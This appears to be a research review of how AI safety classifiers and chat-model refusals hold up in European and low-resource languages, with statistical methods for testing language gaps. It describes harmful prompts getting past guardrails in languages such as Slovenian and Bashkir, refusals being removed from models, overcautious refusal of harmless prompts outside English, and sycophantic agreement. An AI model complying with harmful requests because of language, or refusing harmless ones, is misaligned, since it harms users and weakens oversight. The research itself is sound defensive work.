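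Safety classifiers can transfer to languages related to those in their training data, but this is far from guaranteed. CREST was trained on 13 languages, one or two from each group, including English, German, Spanish, Czech and Finnish from the EU. Averaged over six tests, its larger version had an F1 of about 86.3 in English, and 86.1 in French, 86.1 in Italian and 85.3 in Portuguese, none of which were in its safety data. DuoGuard, whose safety data was mostly English with some French, Spanish and German, averaged about 73 in English, 67 in Portuguese and 61 in Italian.

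Bansal and Mishra give results for only one smaller EU language outside the training set, Slovenian. Four of their six tests contain only unsafe prompts, so the F1 scores on those four can be converted into miss rates.

| Test | Smaller CREST, English | Smaller CREST, Slovenian | Larger CREST, English | Larger CREST, Slovenian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 32.1% | 31.7% | 23.2% | 17.8% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 6.7% |
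| RedTeam-2K | 27.1% | 29.0% | 29.4% | 28.9% |
| JBB-Judge | 27.4% | 33.8% | 20.2% | 19.5% |

The smaller version misses more harmful prompts in Slovenian than in English on three of the four tests. The larger version misses slightly fewer in Slovenian on all four, but this doesn't mean it recognises harm better there. On the two tests that also contain safe prompts, its F1 was lower in Slovenian, by 3.7 points on one and 0.9 on the other. It may flag more prompts of every kind in Slovenian, including safe ones, which would explain both results.

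The miss rates are also high in English, at 20% or more on three of the tests. That probably matters more to someone choosing a classifier than the difference between the two languages. The Slovenian prompts are machine translations, so the tests barely measure how well the classifier handles slang or local references. The published language groups include every official EU language except Greek and Maltese, but it is not yet known whether the classifier works as well in Latvian or Irish as in Slovenian.

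### A classifier for one language

*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) tests what a classifier gains from specialising in Polish. Its dataset has more than 7,000 Polish texts, mostly answers from chat models. Llama Guard labelled the texts, and annotators then checked and corrected the labels. The test set has 700 unsafe texts, 50 for each of 14 kinds of harm, and 200 safe ones. A second version has the same texts with typing errors, missing accents and similar changes.

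The researchers trained HerBERT, a small Polish language model, on the remaining texts. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for detecting unsafe and safe texts. A classifier that flagged every text would score about 44.

| Classifier | Polish | Altered Polish | Machine translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, PL-Guard training data only | 92.7 | 91.3 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, with extra Polish training | 93.8 | 81.4 | – |
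| PolyGuard, 7B version | 92.4 | 88.2 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.9 | 80.3 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.2 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.0 | 75.3 | 78.6 |

On unaltered Polish, HerBERT scored barely higher than PolyGuard, and with 900 texts the difference could easily be due to chance. HerBERT also had an advantage because its training and test texts come from the same collection. Its clearest strength is on altered text, where it lost only 1.4 points, compared with 4.2 for PolyGuard and 12.4 for the retrained Llama Guard.

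HerBERT did much worse on unfamiliar texts. On a Polish translation of the WildGuard test set, the version trained only on PL-Guard data scored 67.8. Adding Polish translations of PolyGuard's and WildGuard's training data raised this to 82.8, but the same model scored only 63.7 on the English originals. Llama Guard 3 without extra training had practically no gap on this test, scoring 78.4 in Polish and 78.9 in English, even though Polish is not one of the eight languages it officially supports.

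Multilingual classifiers can also raise too many false alarms in Polish. On prompts from real users, Wróbel and colleagues found false alarm rates of 16 to 17% for some of them, judged by each classifier's own definition of harm. The rate for the smaller Bielik Guard model was around 1%. Annotators only looked at texts that at least one classifier had flagged, so the comparison doesn't measure how many unsafe prompts each one missed. There is also no matching comparison in English, so the false alarms may not be specific to Polish.

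### Translating into English first

A developer could also translate every text into English and run an English classifier on the result. This should appear to work very well on translated test sets. The German prompts in PolyGuardPrompts were translated from English, so a perfect translation back would raise the F1 of Nemotron Safety Guard v2 from 56.6 to its English level of 82.7, which is higher than the 78.9 that v3 scores on the German text directly.

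Yao and colleagues translated their voice assistant requests into English, which reduced the average gap at the 0.9 threshold from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 points. These requests were originally in English too, and 18.4% of the translations matched the original wording exactly, ignoring case, punctuation and spacing. But the gap also shrank when the researchers left out the exact matches.

Translating texts into English before classifying them works less well when the texts weren't originally English. In the PL-Guard table, all three classifiers with scores for both versions did worse on the English translation than on the Polish text, by 5 to 7 points. Llama Guard's drop may come partly from the labels, which began as its own classifications of the Polish texts, but this wouldn't explain the drops for the two GPT models. Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't check the translations by hand,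 so a better translation system might reduce the drop.

Translation also adds a delay, and the classifier cannot catch harm that the translation has lost. General-purpose language models may refuse to translate harmful text. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that when such models were used to translate its training data, they typically refused 5 to 20% of the harmful texts, depending on the language. Systems built only for translation mostly avoid this problem, which is one reason Joshi and colleagues chose Google Translate.

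### Which option makes sense for the EU?

For the larger EU languages, a single multilingual classifier seems the best starting point. PolyGuard nearly matched the Polish specialist on Polish text, and it can also handle a user who switches to English or German. Separate classifiers for 24 languages would need separate training data and some way to send each text to the right one. A specialist may be worth adding where altered spelling is common or false alarms are a serious problem. Translation makes more sense for languages the multilingual classifier handles badly, provided the translation is good. Good translation is less likely in languages with little text.

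A multilingual classifier needs both safe and unsafe examples in each language. In an early version of HaloGuard 1.0, only the harmful examples had translations, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather as harmful with near certainty. The same mistake could affect Greek and Bulgarian, the two official EU languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

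It also makes sense to check the threshold in each language, but this takes more labelled texts than one might expect. Yao and colleagues used 83 labelled requests per language to set separate thresholds, aiming for an error rate of at most 5% among the requests handled automatically. On new requests, the error rate exceeded that limit in 17 of the 51 languages. A more cautious method accepts a threshold only if it is 90% certain to meet the limit. With 300 labelled requests per language, this method found an acceptable threshold in 63% and 55% of trials for two classifiers, but in only 11% for the third. A safety classifier's miss rate depends only on the unsafe texts, so a few hundred ordinary user prompts, most of them harmless, would not be enough to set its threshold.

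## Why would safety training in English carry over incompletely to other languages?

Adding safety examples in other languages closed most of the gap with English for at least one safety classifier, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard. The causes are harder to separate in chat models. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues point to scarce text for the first stage of training, scarce safety examples and differences between the languages themselves. Other researchers suspect that the gap comes from the way models split words into pieces, or from harms that only a local would recognise.

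These conditions tend to occur together. Maltese, for example, has very little web text and hardly any safety data, so either shortage could explain a high failure rate in Maltese. Experiments that change one condition at a time are more informative than comparisons between languages, but there are few such experiments.

### Safety examples mostly in English

The most direct test for European languages is a set of training experiments with RefusEU. Krasnodębska and colleagues took copies of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B whose refusal mechanism other developers had disabled, and trained them to refuse again using direct preference optimization and a different selection of languages each time. The table shows average failure rates on the RefusEU test. The larger languages are English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, and the smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian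 and Latvian.

| Languages in the training data | Examples | 8B, larger languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, larger languages | 70B, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| The six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
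| All 12 (balanced) | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |

Most of the effect of English training carried over. In the 70B model, fewer than 3,000 English examples cut the failure rate in the smaller languages from 69% to 9%, though balanced training cut it to below 1%. After English-only training, the model still failed on 19.8% of the Slovenian questions and 13.5% of the Slovak ones, compared with 2.1% in Polish and 0.05% in English.

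Balanced training also used 12 times as many examples, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from the languages rather than the quantity of data. Training on the six larger languages used six times as many examples as English-only training and still left a failure rate of 5.18% in the smaller ones. Adding the smaller languages only doubled the data, yet that rate fell to 0.77%. This suggests the languages matter, but a cleaner test would keep the number of examples fixed, for instance by spreading 2,889 examples over all 12 languages.

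The 8B model showed the opposite pattern in the smaller languages, with a failure rate of 3.29% after English-only training and 5.98% after balanced training. Averaged over all 12 languages, balanced training also gave the 8B model the highest failure rate of the four selections, 3.52%, compared with 2.52% for English only. These results contradict the paper's summary and the project page from NASK, the Polish research institute behind RefusEU, which both report that balanced training gave the lowest failure rates for both model sizes.

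However, the 8B model's failure rates are low partly because English-only training damaged its ability to use other languages. After this training, it answered only 23% of the Slovak questions in Slovak and 41% of the Czech ones in Czech. On ordinary writing tasks in the smaller languages, a model judge gave it an average of 1.1 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 1.7 after balanced training and 2.7 for the model Meta released. A model that can barely do a task in Slovak will not give many usable answers to harmful questions in Slovak. The 70B model nearly always replied in the language of the question, so its results are better evidence that English examples alone are not enough.

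Both models had also been through Meta's safety training before anyone disabled their refusals. They may have kept some ability to recognize harmful content in Slovenian or Latvian, which the English examples then reactivated. English training might carry over less well in a model with no earlier safety training.

### Do related languages protect each other?

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. They used the same number of examples for each language, so differences between the resulting models could not come from the number of examples. The table shows how often some of these models failed on Polish and Czech questions, and how often they replied in the language of the question.

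| Training language | Failure rate, Polish | Replies in Polish | Failure rate, Czech | Replies in Czech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0% | 76% | 2.4% | 41% |
| French | 2.3% | 25% | 1.9% | 13% |
| German | 2.9% | 7% | 2.6% | 8% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 77% | 5.6% | 26% |
| Czech | 3.9% | 24% | 1.2% | 46% |
| Slovak | 12.8% | 42% | 4.6% | 65% |
| Latvian | 33.0% | 19% | 23.9% | 24% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish, because failure rates in two related languages tend to be similar after the same training. Polish and Czech do have similar rates in most cases, but this does not show that training in one protects the other especially well. Training in English, French or German protected Polish better than training in Czech did, and training in Slovak did much worse. Training in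 those same three languages also protected Czech better than training in Polish or Slovak did. Lithuanian and Latvian are also closely related, but the failure rate in Lithuanian was 18.0% after Latvian training, compared with 3.4% after English training.

English was the best single training language. After training in English, the average failure rate in the other 11 languages was 2.7%, compared with 22.0% after training in Latvian. One possible reason is that the model understands English best and so generalizes better from English examples. Another is that the Latvian examples were worse, since Llama wrote the refusals and its Latvian is weak. Either way, English examples transfer well, so the problem with English-only safety data seems to be what it leaves out.

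Small differences in failure rates may not mean much, because the reply columns show that the models didn't always answer in the language of the question. The model with German training had a low failure rate in Polish, but it answered only 7% of the Polish questions in Polish. Replying in another language doesn't guarantee safety, though, as the model with Latvian training also rarely replied in Polish and still failed on a third of the questions.

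### Less training text

A model trained on little Latvian text may not understand a Latvian request well enough to recognise it as harmful. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of effect in a related problem, models' tendency to agree with whatever opinion a user expresses. They gave six open models a statement in 38 languages and two prewritten replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing or refusing, and recorded which reply each model assigned a higher probability.

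All six models agreed most often in the five languages, including Khmer and Lao, that are almost absent from the usual training data. Mistral 7B's rate was 28.0% in 19 high-resource languages, 52.8% in 14 languages with less text and 57.2% in those five. Llama 3.1 8B's rates were 24.1%, 31.5% and 35.2%.

Part of this rise could come from models not understanding the statements. A model that understood nothing and picked a reply at random would agree 50% of the time, which is not far from Mistral's rate in the two groups with less text. Random choice can't explain every result, since several models agreed with more than 70% of the statements on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But the gap between languages was about as large for harmless topics like technology as for illegal activities. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 18.2 percentage points on neutral topics and 19.8 on dangerous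 ones. Shah and colleagues take this to mean that safety training gives no extra protection on the topics where it matters most. It could equally mean that the models are worse at these languages in general, and that safety training has little to do with the gap.

The amount of text a model learned from in a language may matter more than that language's share of the web. Two of the six models, Gemma 3 12B and the Indian model Sarvam-M, agreed about as often in the 14 languages with less text as in the high-resource ones. Shah and colleagues attribute this to special training for those languages. The results for Apertus 70B showed that the amount of web text is an unreliable guide within the EU too.

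### Words split into more tokens

Language models read text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text using a fixed vocabulary, which developers usually build from text with a lot of English in it. A common English word is often a single token, while a word in a smaller language may take several. Shah and colleagues suspect that this fragmentation obscures the meaning of a harmful request, so the model doesn't refuse it.

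One study found that general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen agreed more often in languages with more tokens per word. It also cites Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M as evidence that tokenization causes this, because both have tokenizers that suit Indian scripts and both did well in Indian languages. But these models also had more training data in those languages, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training data.

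A controlled experiment gives some reason to doubt that tokens are the main cause. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, trained 39 small models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and varied only the tokenizer. Every tokenizer had a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens, but one covered 419 languages, which left few tokens for each, while others covered 20, five or two.

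Models with more vocabulary per language represented a sentence and its translation more similarly. A model processes text in successive stages called layers, and the difference appeared mostly in the earlier ones. For English and German, the model matched at least 90% of sentences with their translations by layer 10 when the tokenizer covered two languages, but not until layer 13 when it covered 419.

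However, the greater similarity did not help the models apply what they had learned in one language to another. Von Rad and colleagues measured this by comparing a model trained on, say, French alone with one trained on the same amount of French plus an equal amount of English:

transfer = (error of the French model − error of the bilingual model) / error of the French model

The error measures how badly the model predicts French text. Adding English helped French most, made little difference to German, and made Arabic and Chinese slightly worse. This order was the same with all four tokenizers, and no tokenizer changed the average by more than half a percentage point.

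These models had only a billion parameters and no safety training, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect on refusals. All five languages also have plenty of text, whereas fragmentation is likely to be worse in a language like Maltese. Still, the experiment shows that making languages look more alike inside a model doesn't necessarily make skills transfer better.

### Refusal is similar across languages, but harmful prompts stand out less

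Researchers can also look for the cause inside the model. At each layer, a model represents a prompt as thousands of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. Harmful prompts tend to lie in one region and harmless ones in another. The line from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one is called the refusal direction, because the model is more likely to refuse a prompt that lies further along it.

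*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the refusal direction, an internal signal that leads a model to refuse, in 14 languages, including English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Polish, and found that the directions were nearly parallel. Strengthening the direction measured in English, German or Thai made three models refuse almost all harmful prompts in most of the other languages too. The models therefore seem to use much the same signal to refuse in different languages, which would explain why English safety training carries over at all.

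The distance between harmful and harmless prompts was less consistent. Wang and colleagues measured it with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to the other prompts in its own group and b its average distance to the prompts in the other group. The score is then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all prompts. It is close to 1 if the two groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap.

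| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

In all three models, the groups were furthest apart in English. In Llama, a prompt's distance from its own group was very roughly half its distance from the other group in English, and nearly 80% of it in German. So a model could have the same refusal signal in both languages, but the signal might push it less strongly towards refusing in German.

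The harmful prompts that the models failed to refuse support this explanation, because their internal representations lay between the two groups. When Wang and colleagues shifted these representations towards those of the refused prompts, the models refused nearly all the prompts they had previously failed to refuse.

The silhouette scores are weaker evidence. Llama's score is higher in Yoruba than in German, yet Llama complied with 82.9% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even though they are not well separated from the harmless ones. The order of the scores matches the order of the failure rates only in Gemma. German is the only EU language besides English with a published score, so it is unknown how well these models separate the prompts in Latvian or Maltese.

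Newer work suggests that refusal is less universal across languages than it first appeared. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5 14B with Bashkir, Tajik and Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian and Ukrainian.

| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% |
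| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% |

Here the languages rank in almost the same order by score as by refusal rate. The refusal direction was close to the English one only in Belarusian. In Bashkir, it was at right angles to the English direction at the layer Ivanova measured, though the two were more similar in later layers. Strengthening the English signal cut the non-refusal rate on harmful prompts to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. So similarity to the English direction seems to be a matter of degree, and to fade in languages where the model hardly refuses anything.

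Ivanova tested a single model on machine-translated prompts, which she checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. A garbled prompt is neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless, so bad translations could also bring the harmful and harmless groups closer together. A reply that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. In Belarusian, only about 16% of the prompts got a harmful answer.

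Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found an even weaker signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated how much of the English refusal direction remains in another language:

retained share = (English direction · other direction) / (English direction · English direction)

The dots stand for the dot product, which is zero for two directions at right angles. The share is 100% if the other language reproduces the English signal completely. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in half of them. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The models also wrote badly in these languages, often repeating themselves or copying the prompt, so it is hard to separate a failure of safety training from a general lack of skill in the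 language.

A shortage of text or of safety examples could cause weak separation, so it does not really compete with those explanations. Wang and colleagues point out that they measured the point at which the model decides to refuse, by which time it must already have recognised the harm. Their scores therefore cannot show whether a model failed to recognise the harm in a German prompt or recognised it and failed to act on it.

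### Harms that depend on local knowledge

English safety examples are unlikely to include a Slovak slur or the name of a Hungarian extremist group, so a model might not learn to refuse requests that involve them. If this is a major cause of the gap, prompts with local content should get past the guardrails more often than direct translations of English prompts.

Local content has so far mostly not made safety guardrails fail more often. In MSafeTemp's controlled comparison, local and generic terms led to failures about equally often. Oppong and colleagues had native speakers rewrite translated prompts to fit the local culture, and the share of the refusal signal that was retained changed by no more than about 3 percentage points. In most cases, there was hardly any refusal signal left for the local content to weaken. But even for Swahili in Llama, where some remained, the share was 27% for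 the plain translations and 28% for the rewritten prompts.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that culture plays a role. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts that were unusually hard or easy to refuse in Chinese, Thai or Bengali, and judged that 12 had a cultural or conceptual mismatch. Some mentioned American institutions or slurs, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. However, the speakers did not rate a comparison group of ordinary prompts, so such mismatches may be just as common in those. The American references are also unfamiliar to the speakers, which is a different problem from a model not recognizing local harms.

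The kinds of harm don't fit the explanation well either. The prompts that were much harder for models to refuse in another language than in English were more often about theft, property crime and weapons than about discrimination, which presumably depends more on local knowledge. Local content may still affect which requests models fail to refuse.

### Why do some models fail more often in English?

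All of these causes should lead to more failures outside English, but some models fail most often in English. In Zhang and colleagues' test of ten languages, 22 of 61 configurations did so. A configuration is a model with a particular setting for how randomly it chooses its words, so the 22 represent far fewer separate models. They consist of all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude.

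The pattern seems to be real. Zhang and colleagues read 300 pairs of answers and found that the models typically complied in detail in English and refused briefly in the other language. Misunderstanding explained very little of the difference for Grok. On a second set of prompts, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations again failed most often in English, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones, so the pattern depends partly on the prompts.

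Nobody has shown what causes the gap, and Zhang and colleagues say they can't explain the mechanism. One possibility is that prompts written in English become less effective when translated. They consider this unlikely, partly because the pattern also appeared on XSafety, whose makers translated the prompts differently. But XSafety's prompts are translations too, so this is only a partial answer. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

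Llama 3.3 70B failed more often in English than in Dutch, and it was also far less likely to refuse harmless prompts in English. A plausible reason is that developers notice needless refusals mostly in English and train them away there, while the model stays overcautious in other languages. Meta's training data isn't public, so this is a conjecture.

A model may also give more harmful answers in English for reasons unrelated to refusals. On RefusEU, even the copy of Llama 3.1 70B without a refusal mechanism failed far more often in English than in German. Testing such a copy on prompts with the same meaning in both languages, and having people rate the answers, would help show whether the difference comes from the model, the questions or the judges.

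## When is a difference between English and one other language statistically significant?

A gap is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large. The calculation depends on how researchers chose the prompts. If each language has its own prompts, as in RefusEU, the two failure rates come from separate samples. If the prompts are translations of each other, researchers can compare the languages prompt by prompt, which usually lets them detect smaller gaps. Either calculation will be wrong if researchers treat several versions of one prompt, or several answers to it, as independent evidence.

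### Separate prompts in each language

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, hypothetical population of similar questions. The aim is to estimate the failure rate in that population, so a measured rate has sampling error even if the model always answers the same prompt in the same way.

For a failure rate p from n prompts, the standard error, or typical size of that error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the gap between two separate samples, the standard errors combine like this:

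standard error of the gap = √(standard error in English² + standard error in the other language²)

The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 times this value.

On RefusEU, Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful answers to 46 of the 1,400 English questions (3.29%) and 104 of the 1,400 Slovenian ones (7.43%). The standard errors of these rates are 0.48 and 0.70 percentage points, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.85 points. The gap is 4.1 points, with an interval from 2.5 to 5.8.

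To calculate the p-value, we assume that the true failure rate is the same in both languages. The best estimate of that rate is 150 failures in 2,800 questions, or 5.4%, which again gives a standard error of about 0.85 points for the gap. The measured gap is nearly five times the standard error, and chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a million tests. The table gives the results for five languages.

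| Language | Harmful answers (English: 46) | Gap in points | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenian | 104 | +4.1 | 2.5 to 5.8 | 0.000001 |
| Lithuanian | 69 | +1.6 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 0.03 |
| Polish | 46 | 0.0 | −1.3 to 1.3 | 1 |
| French | 13 | −2.4 | −3.4 to −1.3 | 0.00001 |
| German | 5 | −2.9 | −3.9 to −1.9 | below 0.000001 |

The formula is rough when there are only five failures, as in German, but an exact test for German also gives a p-value far below one in a million. The Lithuanian result is much more fragile, since three more harmful answers in English would have raised its p-value to 0.06. The model failed exactly as often in Polish as in English, but the true gap could still be about a percentage point in either direction.

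These intervals cover only chance variation in which questions were included in the test. Krasnodębska and colleagues give different rates for the same model in an appendix, and for some languages this discrepancy matters more than chance. With the appendix's figures, and again assuming 1,400 questions, the Polish gap is 3.5 points (2.0 to 5.1) instead of zero, and the French gap is 0.1 points instead of −2.4. The Lithuanian rate is the same in both places, but the appendix has a lower rate for English, so the p-value falls from 0.03 to 0.002. The German and Slovenian results are the safest, because German is significantly below English and Slovenian significantly above it with either set of figures.

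### Why a significant gap may not be a language effect

A very small p-value rules out chance as the explanation for a difference, but not other causes. The low German rate may come partly from the questions, since the copy of Llama 3.1 70B without a refusal mechanism also failed less often in German (50%, compared with 81% in English). By the same test, the copy's gap is even more significant than the ordinary model's, although the copy had largely stopped refusing in both languages.

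The manual check of RefusEU supports the same conclusion. The reviewer read 100 of the copy's answers in each language, all of which at least one classifier had labelled unsafe. In English, 99 answered the question and 93 were dangerous. In German, only 72 answered the question and 57 were dangerous. One of the German questions seems hard to answer in a very harmful way. In it, a supposed police colonel demands to know how the chatbot itself gave false financial advice. The copy replied with a polite letter about how such matters need careful handling.

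The questions probably don't explain the whole difference, though, because German still does much better than English after an adjustment for the copy's failure rates.

Technical settings can also create a significant difference. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) describes a test that limited every answer to 768 tokens. Text in non-English scripts needs more tokens, so more of those answers were cut short. Cutting an answer short can only make it less specific and convincing, which lowers its harm score. In the EU, this problem would probably be worst in Greek and Bulgarian.

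Zhang and colleagues make a related criticism, that raw failure rates mix the difficulty of the prompts with the effect of the language. They used a statistical model to estimate the two separately. A simpler remedy is to use the same prompts in both languages.

### The same prompts in both languages

In a parallel test set, each prompt has two results, one for each language. Here is an invented test of 1,000 prompts in English and Polish.

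| | Safe answer in English | Harmful answer in English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer in Polish | 935 | 10 | 945 |
| Harmful answer in Polish | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The failure rates are 5.5% in Polish and 4.0% in English, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. An unpaired test, which uses only the totals, gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the gap is not statistically significant.

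The usual paired test is McNemar's test, which uses only the 35 prompts with different results in the two languages. The other 965 don't favour either language. If the model were equally safe in both, each of the 35 prompts would be as likely to fail only in English as only in Polish, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the probability that 35 tosses split 25 to 10 or more unevenly, in either direction:

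p = 2 × [C(35, 0) + C(35, 1) + … + C(35, 10)] / 2³⁵ ≈ 0.017

C(35, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from 35. So the paired test finds a significant gap in the same data.

The reason for the difference is that some prompts are hard to refuse in any language. An unpaired test has to allow for the possibility that one language got more of these hard prompts by luck. On a parallel test set, both languages have the same ones, and Miller shows how much this helps:

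variance of the paired gap = variance of the unpaired gap − 2 × covariance / n

The covariance is positive when the same prompts tend to fail in both languages. In the invented test, accounting for it narrows the 95% interval from between −0.4 and 3.4 points to between 0.3 and 2.7 points. Separate samples would need about 2,600 prompts per language to give an interval that narrow.

Pairing helps only if prompts that fail in English are more likely than others to fail in Polish. If failures in the two languages were independent, only about two of the 1,000 prompts would fail in both, and the paired test would do no better than the unpaired one. Miller considers pairing a way to gain precision without more data when two models answer the same questions, because even unrelated models tend to agree somewhat on which questions are hard. The same should usually be true of one model tested in two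 languages.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) used McNemar's test in French and German, but to compare prompts rather than languages. It examined whether small models refuse more often when a preface sets the request in the context of a supreme court, using each text with and without the preface. For texts about violence, the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose with the preface from 15% to 40% in French and from 13% to 54% in German. Over all topics, the increase was significant for three of the four models in both languages.

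A paired test cannot correct for mistranslated prompts. Suppose 4 of the 55 prompts that failed in Polish had become harmless in translation, and all 4 were among the 25 that failed only in Polish. Without them, 21 prompts failed only in Polish and 10 only in English, and the p-value rises to 0.07. Kanepajs and colleagues found a larger share of bad translations than 4 in 55 among the prompts that got past the guardrails in Latvian.

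To allow a paired test, researchers would need to publish the result for each prompt in both languages, because failure rates alone don't show how many prompts failed in both. *evalci* (2026) describes a small Python library that calculates intervals and runs significance tests from a table of per-prompt results.

### Several versions of one prompt

Many test sets are large because they contain many versions of the same requests. MSafeTemp has up to 15 generic harmful versions of each of its 200 HarmBench requests, or up to 3,000 prompts per language. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next, so the fifteenth version adds much less information than a prompt about something new.

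Statisticians call such a group of related prompts a cluster. If each cluster has m prompts and the correlation between results in the same cluster is r, then N prompts carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 3,000 prompts, 15 versions per request and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of prompts is 3,000 / (1 + 14 × 0.5), or 375. For a failure rate of 5%, the 95% interval should be about ±2.2 points. A calculation that ignored the clusters would give ±0.8 points. If the correlation were only 0.1, the effective number would be 1,250. If every version of a request always got the same result, the effective number would be 200, the number of requests.

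The real correlation is probably well below 1. Neuwinger and colleagues found that 60 to 100% of the harmful answers came from templates that failed with some of their harmful terms but not others. Testing each template with only one set of terms would have missed about half of the templates that could fail, so the extra versions are useful even though they are not independent.

The interval reported for Llama 3.1 8B on the English templates, 7.3% to 12.7%, is about as wide as 470 independent prompts would give. If the estimate used nearly all of the 3,000 possible English prompts, the correlation between outcomes for the same request was around 0.4.

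In the tests Miller examined, allowing for clusters made the standard error up to three times as large. It nearly doubled for a set of maths problems that were each translated into ten languages. A failure rate averaged over the EU's languages has the same problem, because 200 requests translated into 24 languages form 200 clusters, not 4,800 independent requests.

How much clustering adds to the uncertainty of a gap between two languages depends on how similar the differences are within each cluster. If all 15 versions of a request fail in both English and Polish, every difference is zero, so the request doesn't make the gap any less certain. If all 15 fail only in Polish, they shift the gap in the same direction and should count as little more than one piece of evidence.

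A simple way to allow for this is to bootstrap over the original requests. A program draws 200 requests at random, with replacement, from the 200 in the test, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every version of each drawn request in both languages and calculates the gap. After several thousand repetitions, the range covering the middle 95% of the gaps is the 95% confidence interval. Drawing individual prompts instead of whole requests would give an interval that is too narrow.

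Another option is a regression that groups the answers by prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses one for 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, each in English and five Indian languages, because treating the answers to one prompt as independent would understate the standard errors.

RefusEU may have clusters too, although its questions are not versions of a fixed list. The model that wrote them received the same combinations of offence and style many times, so some questions are probably very similar. The unpaired tests above ignore this similarity. The Slovenian gap would stay significant unless the variance were six times as large, but a 25% increase would be enough to make the Lithuanian gap non-significant. If the questions came in groups of five, a correlation of 0.07 within each group would raise the Lithuanian p-value above 0.05.

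### Several answers to one prompt

Running each prompt several times, as Zhang and colleagues did, makes the result for each prompt more precise, but ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts are not 10,000 independent observations.

Miller recommends averaging the answers to each prompt and then treating the averages as the data. With K answers per prompt,

variance of the failure rate = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n

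Increasing K reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the model's random choices. The only way to reduce the uncertainty from differences between prompts is to add more prompts.

How much repeating prompts helps depends on how consistent the model's answers are. The table shows two invented models, each with a failure rate of 5% on 1,000 prompts. The first gives harmful answers to 10% of the prompts, each about half the time, and never to the rest. The second always gives harmful answers to the same 5%.

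| Model | One answer per prompt | Ten answers, averaged by prompt | Ten answers, wrongly treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails half the time on 10% of prompts | ±1.4 points | ±1.0 points | ±0.4 points |
| Always fails on 5% of prompts | ±1.4 points | ±1.4 points | ±0.4 points |

For the consistent model, the nine extra answers per prompt add no information, and treating all 10,000 answers as independent makes the interval less than a third as wide as it should be. To compare two languages on a parallel test set, researchers can subtract the English average from the other language's average for each prompt. They can then calculate the standard error of the gap by dividing the variance of these differences by n, the number of prompts, and taking the square root. McNemar's test doesn't apply to these averages because it requires binary results, and an average can be a fraction.

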